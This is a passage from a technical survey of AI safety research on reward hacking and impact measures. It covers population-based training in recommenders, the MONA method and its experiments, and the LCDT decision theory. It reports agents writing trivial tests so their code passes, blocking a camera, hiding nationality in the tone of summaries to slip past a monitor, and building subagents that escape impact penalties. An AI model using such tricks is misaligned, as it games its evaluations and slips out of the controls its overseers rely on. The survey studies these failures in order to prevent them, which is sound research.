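Krueger and colleagues also built the recommender simulation that later work used to test path-specific objectives. They trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without population-based training, and repeated the comparison 20 times. The outer level ranked the recommenders by accuracy every ten steps.

Selection made the recommenders more accurate, and sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically accounted for nearly all the activity.

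Some of this could be a side effect of accuracy, since accurate recommendations shift interests more in this simulation. The researchers therefore compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Below about 60% accuracy, those trained with selection caused less change than the others, and above 60% they caused more. This suggests that only fairly capable recommenders exploit the incentive that selection reveals. Selection caused extra change only when the initial mix of users was roughly even and users' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

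### Moving learners between environments

Their proposed fix, context swapping, runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to whichever learner enters that copy next. Cooperation therefore improves a rival's ranking instead of the cooperator's own.

In both the game and the prediction task, this made the unwanted behaviour almost as rare as it was without an outer level. It also prevented Q-learning agents from ever settling into cooperation. It was less effective in small populations with short intervals. With ten learners ranked after every round, cooperation remained as high as 20%. This may be because frequent copying soon makes the members of a small population closely related, so a cooperator often inherits its environment from a copy of itself.

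Context swapping did not work in the recommender simulation. It had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed when combined with population-based training, and mainly slowed learning without it. Krueger and colleagues point out that once the user groups have diverged, the best recommendations for one group may be wrong for another.

In their work on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues interpret context swapping as a restricted policy baseline and identify two faults in it. The first is that learners reuse environments. With 20 groups of users, a recommender returns to the same group every 20 steps and can benefit from any change that has lasted that long. Swapping therefore weakens the incentive without removing it.

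The other fault is that the swapped groups start out alike but become less alike over time, because each accumulates the effects of every recommender that has served it. After a few hundred steps, another group's users are no longer a good guide to how the present users would have developed without the recommender's latest choice. A proper policy baseline avoids this by restarting at each decision.

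In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, context swapping eventually increased the drift in users' interests. They explain that constantly changing users acted as regularisation, which limits overfitting, so the recommenders became more accurate and shifted interests more. Their own method addresses the incentive where it arises, by ranking recommenders on a path-specific score. The same reasoning applies to every other stage that ranks agents.

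### Myopic training with an overseer's foresight

A different approach keeps training myopic throughout and supplies foresight from outside. Farquhar and colleagues develop it in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired plan that needs at least two steps. The mailing tool and the campaign that narrows a reader's taste are two such steps.

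An ordinary reinforcement learner in state s chooses the action a that maximises its immediate reward plus the expected, usually discounted, sum of its later rewards. A MONA agent instead maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without observing the action's consequences.

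Building the mailing tool earns 4 now, and showing plain content earns 5. If the overseer expects two ordinary steps worth 5 each after either choice, building the tool totals 14 and showing plain content totals 15, so the recommender shows plain content. If the overseer also expects the tool to save work worth 3, building it totals 17, and the recommender builds it for a reason the overseer understands. Hooked content would bring in 10 after a campaign, but this affects the score only if the overseer foresees it and approves.

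The paper's Theorem 3.1 uses the graphical test to show that this training leaves no control incentive beyond the present step. If action aᵢ leads to state sᵢ, paths run from aᵢ through sᵢ to the immediate reward and the approval, so the MONA agent has a control incentive over the state, the reward and the approval. The reward and the approval are its only utilities, and no later state has a path to either. For an ordinary agent, a path runs from aᵢ through sᵢ and each later state to every later reward.

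MONA removes much more than a path-specific objective does. It removes later effects through both the robust state and the delicate state, so designers don't have to decide which parts of the world are delicate, but any useful foresight has to come from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected later reward under an optimal policy, the MONA agent is optimal. If it equals the expected later reward under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state.

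MONA will still miss good plans that no overseer would recognise. The MONA paper's example is the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Top players first took the move for a blunder, so it would have earned little approval under MONA.

The theorem describes how training updates a single agent, so selecting between agents or training settings could restore the incentive that MONA removes. If developers trained 20 MONA agents and kept the one with the highest total reward, they would select for any multi-step hacks that had appeared by chance. Even choosing a learning rate by total reward would apply some of this pressure. In their language-model experiments, Farquhar and colleagues chose such settings so that both MONA and ordinary training worked, rather than to maximise any particular quantity.

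### Writing tests and blocking a camera

The first experiment models an agent that helps define its own success. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for a solution. A second model rewards it for valid and correct tests, but not for tests that cover the whole problem. The agent then writes the code, and its reward depends on how many of its own tests the code passes.

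Ordinary training and MONA used exactly the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the tests with the reward the code earned later. (The researchers prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, since it could otherwise solve most problems before training began.)

Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but did better on the thorough tests. It tried writing trivial tests during training but never adopted the strategy, because writing them earned it no extra reward in that step. The difference between the methods held across ten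 random seeds for each.

The second experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, and the camera then detects the box and ends the episode. But the agent earns a reward of 1 for each box in the hole, so it can earn more by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. The researchers calculated the approval as the expected later reward of a policy that behaves as intended, and sometimes added random noise.

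A fully myopic agent with exact approval pushed in one box and stopped. As the researchers lengthened the horizon over which the agent maximised reward, it increasingly learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise it performed well without hacking at some horizons. With no approval, it also needed a longer horizon to do the task, though it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

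To check whether MONA worked in these experiments only because its agents never practised the hack enough to learn it, the researchers started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera. This agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as an untrained agent took to learn the intended behaviour, so the incentive itself must have changed.

The evidence comes from environments the researchers designed to make hacking easy to produce and observe. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but settled on competitive bidding. They also settled on it under MONA, so the comparison was inconclusive. Longer-horizon training rewards multi-step hacks, but agents may still fail to discover them or keep using them.

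### Approval that depends on outcomes

The most informative failure in *MONA* comes from a third environment, in which the model assesses loan applications. The model writes a summary that should omit the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application using only that summary. By design, nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary.

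Ordinary training produced almost perfect decisions and almost no penalties. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. For one application, it wrote that a Welsh teacher had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed the teacher to an Englishwoman with identical finances, it wrote that she had very little disposable income. Swapping the nationalities across the data sharply reduced the model's score, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

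Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the source of the approval. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let that copy decide on the loan, and used the reward for its decision as the approval, instead of judging the summary by how it looked. This seems a sensible way to measure whether a summary is useful. The agent still learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy's decisions followed the tone, even though the copy doesn't learn and so can't develop a code with the agent. Multi-step reward hacking had returned, although the agent was still maximising the reward for a single step.

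This happens because freezing the later decision turns it into an ordinary variable in the graph, as an imputed policy does, but leaves the path through it. The summary affects the frozen copy's decision, and that decision affects the reward, which is now the approval. In the mailing example, if the overseer waits to see what the tool brings in and reports 14 as the approval for building it, the total is 18, compared with 15 for plain content. The score is the ordinary one again, even though the horizon is still one step.

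A further test suggests that the hack needs little coordination. The researchers had a frozen model make the loan decisions from summaries that the agent wrote under ordinary training. Early in training, the frozen model did nearly as well as the agent itself, so the agent was exploiting the way an untrained reader responds to tone. The agent became better than the frozen model at decoding its own summaries only later. Any approver who judges by the outcome could reward such a summary, as long as whoever acts on it responds to the tone.

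*MONA* ranks six ways to form approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer forms the approval | What the agent can still gain from |
|---|---|
| Predicts how the overseer would finish the task, and whether the action helps | Actions that fit the overseer's own plan |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Actions whose use the overseer can see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor foresees but doesn't report |
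| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and uses the result | Nudging the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Has the agent finish the task in reality | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

The frozen copy is an example of the fourth method, with a model in place of the overseer. How the third method can restore the incentive is less obvious, because nobody needs to observe the outcome. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality in a summary, correctly predict a high reward, and bid up the approval without mentioning the reason. Accurate prediction can therefore restore the incentive as effectively as observing the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments.

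### Approval from a learned model

In practice, overseers can't judge every action, so designers would probably train a model to predict the overseers' approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this in the camera environment. One classifier estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it would lead to hacking, and the difference between the two estimates served as the approval.

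| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows show results that the original team released, and Heath did not rerun those experiments. The learned-approval run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Its agent mostly failed to push a box into the hole, so it had little chance to block the camera first. The absence of hacking may therefore be due to too little training rather than safe approval. Heath acknowledges that longer training could have brought back the intended behaviour, the hacking or both.

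### Influence on the approver within one step

Under Theorem 3.1, the agent still has a control incentive over its own approval. A MONA agent can gain by making an action look better than it is, for example with a persuasive explanation. Explanations help overseers recognise good plans, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that they also make hacking within a single step more likely. Flattering a user is a familiar example of such hacking, because one response is enough to earn the higher rating.

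This gap matters most when the approver is also the person whose preferences the designers want to protect. Krueger and colleagues note that whenever training uses human feedback, an agent can improve its results by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. MONA stops rewarding an agent for changing a user's preferences now to earn approval next week, but it still rewards changing them in time to earn approval now. If the change lasts, later actions will earn more approval too, so a deliberate change also produces a returning effect.

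Other hacks within a step don't involve persuasion. In the programming experiment, some agents wrote code that checked for each test and returned the expected answer. A small penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this, but MONA itself did not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues argue in a blog post that such hacks are usually easier to detect and less dangerous than long plans, because an agent has fewer ways to undermine the evaluation in one step.

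MONA also can't rule out multi-step hacks. Each step of a hack might look good to the overseer on its own. An agent might also acquire goals that differ from its reward, realize that its later selves will face the same choices, and take a single action now that commits them to a plan. Training doesn't reward this, but it might still produce agents inclined to do it.

All of this depends on how much an agent can do in one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately and far too small to do unacceptable damage. They expect this limit to become severe, and hard to determine, for systems far more capable than people. For an agent that uses a computer, one step may be a single command, which can start a program that keeps running long after the overseer approves the command.

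## Building a second agent that the restriction does not cover

A program that keeps running after an overseer approves it may make its own decisions. If it does, the agent that started it has built a subagent, and a restriction on the original agent doesn't automatically apply to the subagent. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the mobile-game example, developed this argument in a series of posts in February 2020, then combined them in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. He mainly criticized impact penalties that depend on what an agent could do as well as what it does.

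### A penalty on what the agent could do

The main example is attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Designers pick a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random and need have nothing to do with the agent's task. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, the penalty is

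PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Here R is the task reward and λ is the penalty's weight. One natural choice for SCALE is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which makes the penalty a proportion of what the agent could achieve by default.

The auxiliary goals only measure the agent's power, and the agent never pursues them. Taking the absolute value penalises both gains and losses in its ability to achieve them, since an agent that can suddenly achieve many more goals has probably gained resources or control, and one that can achieve far fewer has probably broken something.

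Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, scaled the method to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. They used a single random auxiliary goal and reported only a modest overhead. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* builds on the same formula but allows other scoring functions in place of Q.

Armstrong's argument turns on the fact that each Qᵢ describes what one particular agent could achieve. He calls such penalties indexical.

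### The two buttons

In Armstrong's grid world, a robot gets a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The only auxiliary goal would give a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. Each turn of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which we can take to be 0.9. The robot starts 8 steps from the red button, so it could get at most 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, from the auxiliary goal.

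Two routes lead to the blue button. The short one takes 9 turns and passes beside the red button. The long one takes 28 turns and, because of a one-way door near the end, never brings the robot within 8 moves of the red button. The parts for a second robot lie next to the starting square.

The stepwise baseline is the state the robot would be in if it had skipped only its latest action. A step towards the red button raises the value the robot could get from the auxiliary goal from 0.39 to 0.43, so the penalty is 0.04. A turn spent assembling the subagent carries no penalty, because it leaves the robot as far from the red button as an idle turn would.

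The robot programs the subagent to stand still for two turns and then do whatever the robot wants. Only then does it attach the subagent's legs, which is the last step in building it. This step also incurs no penalty, because the robot could still walk straight to the red button without the subagent getting in its way. From then on the robot stays idle. Its latest action is always the default action, so the real state and the baseline state are identical and the penalty is zero, whatever the subagent does.

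*Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, an earlier post in the series, shows how this could affect a robot's power. A robot has to walk down a long corridor lined with alcoves, and entering an alcove would permanently allow it to teleport. The red button can be reached only by teleporting, so the penalty measures how close the robot is to being able to teleport. With a heavy enough penalty, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest alcove. But if the corridor is long enough, the robot does better by building a subagent, which walks into an alcove and teleports to the blue button. If the robot itself has to be at the button, the subagent can carry it there.

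### The inaction baseline

The inaction baseline supposes that the robot has never acted at all. In the two-button world, this fixes the comparison at 0.43 for the whole episode, so staying idle later doesn't reset it. Suppose for now that the penalty counts only gains in power, has a weight of 1, and is discounted like the reward. If building the subagent takes 5 turns, the robot's options are:

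| Plan | Turns to the blue button | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the short route | 9 | 0.39 | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| Take the long route | 28 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Build a subagent and send it by the short route | 14 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 |

The 0.99 covers only the seven steps up to the square beside the red button. Building the subagent is the best plan, and would still be the best with any building time under 19 turns. Once the subagent is beside the red button, it could press the button in one move. But the penalty measures what the original robot could achieve, and that robot is still 8 steps away.

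To escape the restriction, the robot has to give up some control over the subagent. If the subagent obeyed orders, the robot could shout "go south!" as it passed the red button, and that ability would count as the robot's own power. The robot therefore hardwires the subagent early on to do nothing until it sees that the robot isn't pursuing the auxiliary goal. One reader objected that each robot's behaviour then depends on the other's, which could be circular. Armstrong replied that the subagent only has to get out of the way if the robot starts moving towards the red button.

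The subagent is not completely free, however. Suppose the red button lay across the short route. The robot could then best achieve the auxiliary goal by waiting for the subagent to step on the button, so the robot's attainable reward would rise towards 1 as the subagent approached. To avoid the penalty, the subagent would have to take the long route. Unlike the original robot, the subagent may gain the power to press the button, but it must not use that power.

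This weaker restriction can be easy to satisfy. If the auxiliary goal gave a reward only when a robot spent an odd number of turns on the red button, the subagent could cross the button without getting the reward by pausing there for one extra turn. The original robot couldn't do this, because its penalty depends on the most reward it could get from the auxiliary goal, even if it would stay for an even number of turns.

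### Gains and losses of power

The penalty works better against losses of power. Armstrong considers a version in which the robot starts 15 steps from the red button and the subagent has no legs, so the robot must give up its own. Without legs, what the robot can get from the auxiliary goal falls from 0.21 to 0. An independent subagent can't make up for this, because the robot can't get the button pressed if the subagent never presses it, and the reward is no longer available once the subagent does. The robot can avoid the penalty only by building a subagent that obeys orders, and doing so preserves the power the penalty was meant to protect.

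Let P be the most the robot could get from an auxiliary goal, given how it has programmed the subagent to respond, and let P* be the most the two could get if both pursued the goal. Because P* is never less than P, a penalty that keeps P from falling too low does the same for P*. But if a penalty keeps P from rising too high, P* can still be far higher. The pair can't actually achieve more than P on the auxiliary goal, which is why the subagent in the grid world still may not press the red button.

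Attainable utility preservation penalises both gains and losses, so the subagent has to avoid causing either. For example, it might stay ready to press the red button on the robot's orders, but take exactly eight turns to do it. Armstrong compares this to someone who keeps little cash on hand but carries a bank card.

Some penalties don't refer to any agent. Armstrong's own earlier proposal, "twenty billion questions", compares the expected values of a very large number of variables with their values in the baseline. A subagent that changes those variables incurs the same penalty as the original agent would. Armstrong's overall results, summarised in *Subagents and impact measures*, are:

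| What the penalty counts | Can a subagent neutralise it under the stepwise baseline? | Under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | Yes | No |
| Losses of the agent's power | Yes | No |
| Gains in the agent's power | Yes | Mostly |

Relative reachability, the measure of lost options that Krakovna and colleagues tested on the sushi belt, counts losses of power. Armstrong concludes that subagents leave its purpose largely intact under the inaction baseline. Attainable utility preservation was meant to stop agents from becoming powerful, and he concludes that subagents defeat much of that purpose. The opposite result would have been more useful for limiting an agent's impact.

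The obvious fix is to include the subagent's power in the penalty, but designers would first have to specify what counts as a subagent. Armstrong points out that the robot could also use a boulder, rolling it past the red button towards the blue one. It makes little sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it decided to turn south, but a subagent with a hardwired program can't turn south either. Penalizing every other agent's power would avoid the need to define a subagent, but it would give the robot a reason to stop people from becoming more capable.

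### An agent that restricts itself

An agent can also lower the penalty without building a second agent. The penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so removing some of its own options reduces it. For example, if the robot in the two-button world could prevent itself from turning while it walks, it could take the short route without ever gaining the power to reach the red button.

Another of Armstrong's examples puts numbers on the trade-off. A robot starts 7 steps from a red button and 8 steps from a blue one. The direct path to the blue button passes 3 steps north of the red button and ends 7 steps from it. A detour takes 46 turns and brings the robot as far as 30 steps from the red button. The robot can also, without losing any time, prevent itself from moving south for more than 30 turns.

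Suppose that the blue button pays 2, the red button would pay 1, and γ is again 0.9. Under the stepwise baseline, moving from n steps away from the red button to m steps away costs |0.9ⁿ − 0.9ᵐ|. The costs of successive moves in one direction add up neatly, so walking from 7 steps away to 3 costs 0.9³ − 0.9⁷, or 0.25, and walking out to 7 again costs the same. With a block of 31 turns, the totals are:

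| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the direct path | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Take the detour | 0.02 | 0.87 | −0.86 |
| Block southward moves, then take the direct path | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

After blocking its southward moves, the robot would need 34 turns to reach the red button, because it would have to wait north of the button until the block ended and then take three steps south. The robot is penalized once for this loss of power, and walking past the button no longer changes how soon it could get there. The best length for the block depends on the discount factor. At 0.95, a 31-turn block would do worse than the direct path, but a 12-turn block would still do better.

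Armstrong calls this time inconsistency, meaning that the agent's preferences differ from its future self's. Such an agent will pay to restrict its later choices, so others could exploit it by charging for restrictions. An agent usually restricts itself to prevent something its later self would want to do. But this robot never wanted to go south, so it gives up only actions it would never have taken.

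In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong concludes that the inconsistency comes from assuming the agent could choose the best policy for some other goal, rather than from restarting the stepwise baseline every turn. If a penalty depended only on the current and previous states, it would be an ordinary reward function, and an agent maximising it would have no reason to restrict itself. A penalty can use a baseline that restarts every turn and still depend only on those states. But the best policy for another goal depends on which actions the agent has available, so removing an action can change the penalty even when the state stays the same.

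This diagnosis depends on how designers describe the world. They could include the block in the state, so that a robot blocked from moving south is in a different state from one that is not. The penalty would then depend only on states, and the agent would be formally consistent, but it would still have a reason to enter the state with the block. Armstrong accepts this and concludes that being a reward maximiser is not enough to make an agent consistent in practice.

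A reader of the post questioned whether a free action that the model leaves out is legitimate. If an agent can break its own legs but its model contains no such action, the model is inaccurate, which is a separate problem from a badly designed penalty. The reader also noted that the trick may depend on who calculates the penalty. If something outside the agent calculates it from a fixed list of actions, removing an action from the agent's own controls may not reduce the penalty.

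### Whether rollouts register the subagent

The most direct reply to Armstrong is a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. The comment points out that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses every delayed effect, not only those of a subagent. With inaction rollouts, whatever the subagent would do while the agent stays idle counts against building it.

On this view, the robot escapes the penalty in Armstrong's example only because the subagent never does anything the auxiliary goal measures. Designers could choose auxiliary goals that any subagent would affect. The commenter suggested a goal that rewards reaching any state except the one before the robot builds the subagent. An idle robot stays in that state, but an active subagent soon changes it.

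Armstrong objected that this would require designers to identify subagents in general, a problem he suspects has no solution. The commenter replied that they need only identify the starting state, which seems right for this suggestion. Armstrong's other objection is stronger. Building a subagent may incur a smaller penalty than any other useful action, because the penalty stops once the agent is idle and an intelligent subagent can finely control its effects on the auxiliary goals. Designers who want the agent to do anything useful must set the penalty's weight low enough for it to accept some penalty, and that may also let it build the subagent.

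The two sides nearly agreed on what a subagent achieves. With rollouts, building one amounts to replacing the stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline that starts when the robot builds it. This can be worthwhile in itself. On the winding road, a stepwise baseline with rollouts penalises an agent every time it turns the wheel, but only once if a subagent does the driving.

Armstrong also tried to get around the rollouts themselves. If designers simulate a policy other than the one the agent will really follow, the subagent can behave well whenever it sees the simulated policy and act without restraint otherwise. The first version of his post applied this to inaction rollouts as well, with the robot signalling that it was not in the simulation. A reader pointed out that the signal would itself incur a penalty, because sending it changes the future from one where the subagent stays restrained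 to one where it doesn't. Armstrong corrected the post. With inaction rollouts, an idle agent looks the same in the simulation as in reality, so the subagent can't tell which it is in.

The claim that a subagent completely undermines every penalty under the stepwise baseline therefore holds only without adequate rollouts. But even with an inaction baseline, a penalty on the original agent's power still doesn't limit the power of a subagent that the agent doesn't control. The replies don't refute this, because rollouts capture only what the subagent does, not what it could do. In a comment on *Appendix*, Turner accepted that an agent can make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its actual power, and called this "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement".

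One proposed repair uses the agent's task reward as the auxiliary goal. The agent is then always pursuing the auxiliary goal, so a subagent can't hold back only when the agent pursues it and act freely the rest of the time. But the penalty no longer protects anything irrelevant to the task, so an agent could break a vase without penalty.

The evidence consists of small worlds and a mathematical argument. Armstrong designed the subagents by hand, so no learning agent had to discover them. The evidence supports the claim that the penalty permits such plans, but we can infer little from it about how often training would produce them. Armstrong argues that a far more capable agent would have more actions to choose from and should find such plans more easily, although a large set of auxiliary goals would also impose many more conditions on the subagent.

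### Subagents and path-specific objectives

A path-specific objective refers to the reader's taste, not to anyone's power to change it, so it resembles the penalties that don't mention an agent. In the graph for repeated decisions, the subagent is part of the robust state and lies on a path from the recommender's decision to the reader's taste. Deleting every arrow from the robust state into taste therefore also deletes the subagent's arrow.

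In the mailing example, suppose the recommender can build an assistant instead of a tool. The assistant takes over the second and third steps. It maximises its own ordinary click total, so it will send the campaign, and that total also counts towards the recommender's reward. The recommender's scores are then the same as for the tool. If building the assistant earns 4, the recommender builds it when designers cut only the direct arrow to taste, but not when they cut every path.

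Now suppose the assistant also saves work, so that building it earns 7. It then scores 16 with every path cut, as the tool did, so the recommender builds it. The assistant sends the campaign, the reader's taste narrows, and the real total is 21. With the mailing tool, designers could prevent this by cutting the paths again at the recommender's second decision, but here the assistant makes that decision. The narrowed taste is only a returning effect for the recommender, but the assistant has a control incentive over the reader's taste, so a taste that is merely stable may not withstand the assistant's influence.

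The recommender has no inherent reason to prefer an unrestricted assistant. An assistant with its own path-specific objective would show plain content, and the recommender would score it at 7 + 5 + 5, or 17. The unrestricted assistant scores 16 because the campaign earns 1 less than plain content when its effect on taste doesn't count. But if adding the restriction reduced the 7 to 5, the restricted assistant would score 15, and the recommender would build the unrestricted one because the restriction would lose more points than the campaign does. Armstrong's robot, by contrast, gains from building a subagent because the penalty doesn't cover it.

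Designers could require every subagent to have the same restriction, but they would then have to recognise subagents, a problem that Armstrong's critics avoided. Or they could penalise changes in the reader's taste directly, using an inaction baseline. This covers changes that the assistant causes, but it brings back the recommender's incentive to control taste and the problems of offsetting and long-range prediction.

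The baseline can also come to include the assistant. If the recommender keeps making some decisions and its baseline restarts from the present state each time, the assistant is already running in every baseline after the first step. The recommender can then benefit from the assistant's campaign by preparing hooked content in advance, just as it could when the baseline included its own later campaign. Running the baseline from before the recommender built the assistant avoids this, but that baseline no longer matches the real reader.

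## Assuming that one's actions cannot affect other agents

Even if a recommender gains nothing by narrowing a reader's taste, an unrestricted assistant it builds may still narrow it. A broader approach is to block the paths of influence through the reader, the assistant and every other agent. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger, 2021) describes an agent that chooses each action as if it could not affect anyone's decisions, including its own later ones. Shimi and Hubinger wanted to prevent AI systems from deceiving people, but deception is hard to define, so they looked for a broader condition that rules it out along with a good deal of harmless influence.

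LCDT stands for "lonely causal decision theory". *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains that an agent following ordinary causal decision theory judges each option by its causal effects. An LCDT agent does the same, but first deletes some of those effects from its model.

### The procedure

The agent makes each decision in four steps:

1. It takes a causal graph of its situation in which every decision carries a label, whether the agent, a person or another system makes it.
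2. It finds every path from its present decision to any other decision and deletes the last arrow of each.
3. It works out what the other decisions would be without those arrows, using a fixed prior, which is a set of probabilities for its own action.
4. It calculates the expected utility of each option in the edited graph and carries out the best one in the real world.

Suppose a second agent would choose d with probability P(d | a) after the first agent takes action a, and the prior gives each possible action a′ the probability p(a′). The edited graph replaces P(d | a) with Σ p(a′) P(d | a′), summed over all a′, which is the same whatever the first agent does.

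For example, suppose a person opens a door 90% of the time when a robot asks and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If the robot's prior gives asking and staying silent equal chances, it assumes a 50% chance that the person will open the door whether or not it asks. It therefore sees no benefit in asking, and stays silent if speaking takes any effort. This is the main drawback of LCDT, and Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that such an agent cannot even ask a human to open a door. The agent would also be indifferent between giving a right and a wrong answer if a person had to read the answer before rewarding the agent. An LCDT agent can still learn that people open doors when asked, because it cuts the arrows only when it makes a decision.

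The cut leaves in place any path that doesn't pass through another decision. An LCDT agent can therefore plan for effects many years away, as long as the path to them includes no other decision.

### Imitating a person over several rounds

One use for such an agent is to imitate a person. *Open Problems in Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Hubinger, raises the worry that an imitator might imitate badly now to make later imitation easier. Shimi and Hubinger turned this worry into a test, the iterated imitation problem.

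In each of several rounds, an agent and a person each choose between two actions. In every round but the last, the agent knows what the person will do and earns 1 for doing the same. In the last round, the person acts at random, unless the agent has failed to match in every earlier round, in which case the person copies the agent. A match in the last round earns the agent more than a match in any earlier round.

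Suppose there are five rounds and a match in the last round pays 10. An agent that matches in all of the first four rounds earns 4 and then has an even chance of earning 10 more, for an expected total of 9. An agent that deliberately fails in those four rounds earns 10, so an agent that plans ahead in the ordinary way will do that.

An LCDT agent in the first round deletes the arrows from its action to the person's last decision and to its own later decisions. Suppose its prior assigns an even chance to a match in each of the first four rounds. The chance of four failures is 1/16, so the chance of a match in the last round is 1/16 plus half of 15/16, or 17/32. That round contributes 5.3 to the score, and rounds two to four contribute 1.5.

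| Agent | Score for matching | Score for failing on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, over all five rounds | 4 + 5 = 9 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| LCDT agent, deciding in round one | 1 + 1.5 + 5.3 = 7.8 | 0 + 1.5 + 5.3 = 6.8 |

Matching scores higher by 1 under any prior, because the prior adds the same amount to both scores. The same comparison applies in rounds two to four. In the last round, the agent is indifferent because it assumes that the person's choice doesn't depend on its own.

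Shimi and Hubinger also tried two variants, one that cuts fewer paths and one that cuts more. The first cuts only the paths that run beyond the first other decision. This agent again fails on purpose, because the person's last decision is just one step away. The second assumes that no agent can influence any other. It does well on the imitation problem but cannot model people who consult one another.

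### Changing what a decision brings about

The cut protects other people's decisions but not the results. A reader of the post gave the example of someone about to press one of two buttons. An LCDT agent can't gain by changing which button the person presses, but it can predict the choice and swap what the buttons do.

Suppose a reader presses "next article" nine times in ten and "subscribe" once in ten, and each subscription is worth 10 to a recommender. If the recommender swaps what the buttons do, its expected value per press rises from 1 to 9. The procedure does not block this path, because the swap leads to subscriptions by changing what the buttons do, with no decision along the way.

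Shimi replied that developers could catch the swap in training, because the agent expects nobody to react and so would have no reason to hide it. The reader answered that the agent would have no reason to reveal it either. If developers correct every trick they notice, only the tricks they miss will survive training.

Physical objects cause a similar problem in Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), which cuts paths in an agent's planning model by a more general method. One of its agents makes paperclips and has an input terminal that people can use to correct its reward function. The cut leaves the agent with nothing to gain by influencing the signal from the terminal. But the terminal is made of metal, so the agent might take it apart for spare parts or turn it into paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper metal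 nearby. This changes the world rather than the graph, and it works only if the agent's learned model reflects the change.

### Expecting one's later selves to carry on

An LCDT agent treats its later decisions as another agent's, so it assumes it cannot affect them. It can still follow a plan with several steps if, under its prior, its later self is likely to continue the plan. Shimi and Hubinger describe an agent that starts building a paperclip factory because it expects its later self to keep working on it.

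Suppose the agent can lay the foundations for a factory today, which earns nothing, or do ordinary work, which earns 4. Building the factory tomorrow earns 20 if the foundations are finished and nothing otherwise. The agent deletes the arrow from the foundations to tomorrow's decision, so it assigns the same probability q to building tomorrow whatever it does today. Laying the foundations then has expected earnings of 20q, which is more than ordinary work earns whenever q is above 0.2.

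As with the buttons, the agent changes what the later decision will achieve without influencing the decision itself. A series of such agents could complete a long project without any of them trying to influence the next, as long as each expects the others to continue. This doesn't happen in the imitation problem, because failing on purpose would help the agent only by changing the person's decision.

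The designers could give the agent a prior that it will do nothing after its present action. Then q is 0 and the agent never lays foundations. Another reader pointed out that it would also never gather information or think a problem through in stages, since those help only if it acts again. The prior plays the same role as the imputed policy in a path-specific objective, and Shimi said he didn't know where it should come from.

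### Agents without a label

Someone or something has to supply the labels that the procedure depends on. This is easy in a hand-drawn graph of a game, but a learned model may not contain a separate node for each person. Holtman notes in a comment on the post that a single node may represent a large part of the environment, such as the vases, conveyor belts and people together.

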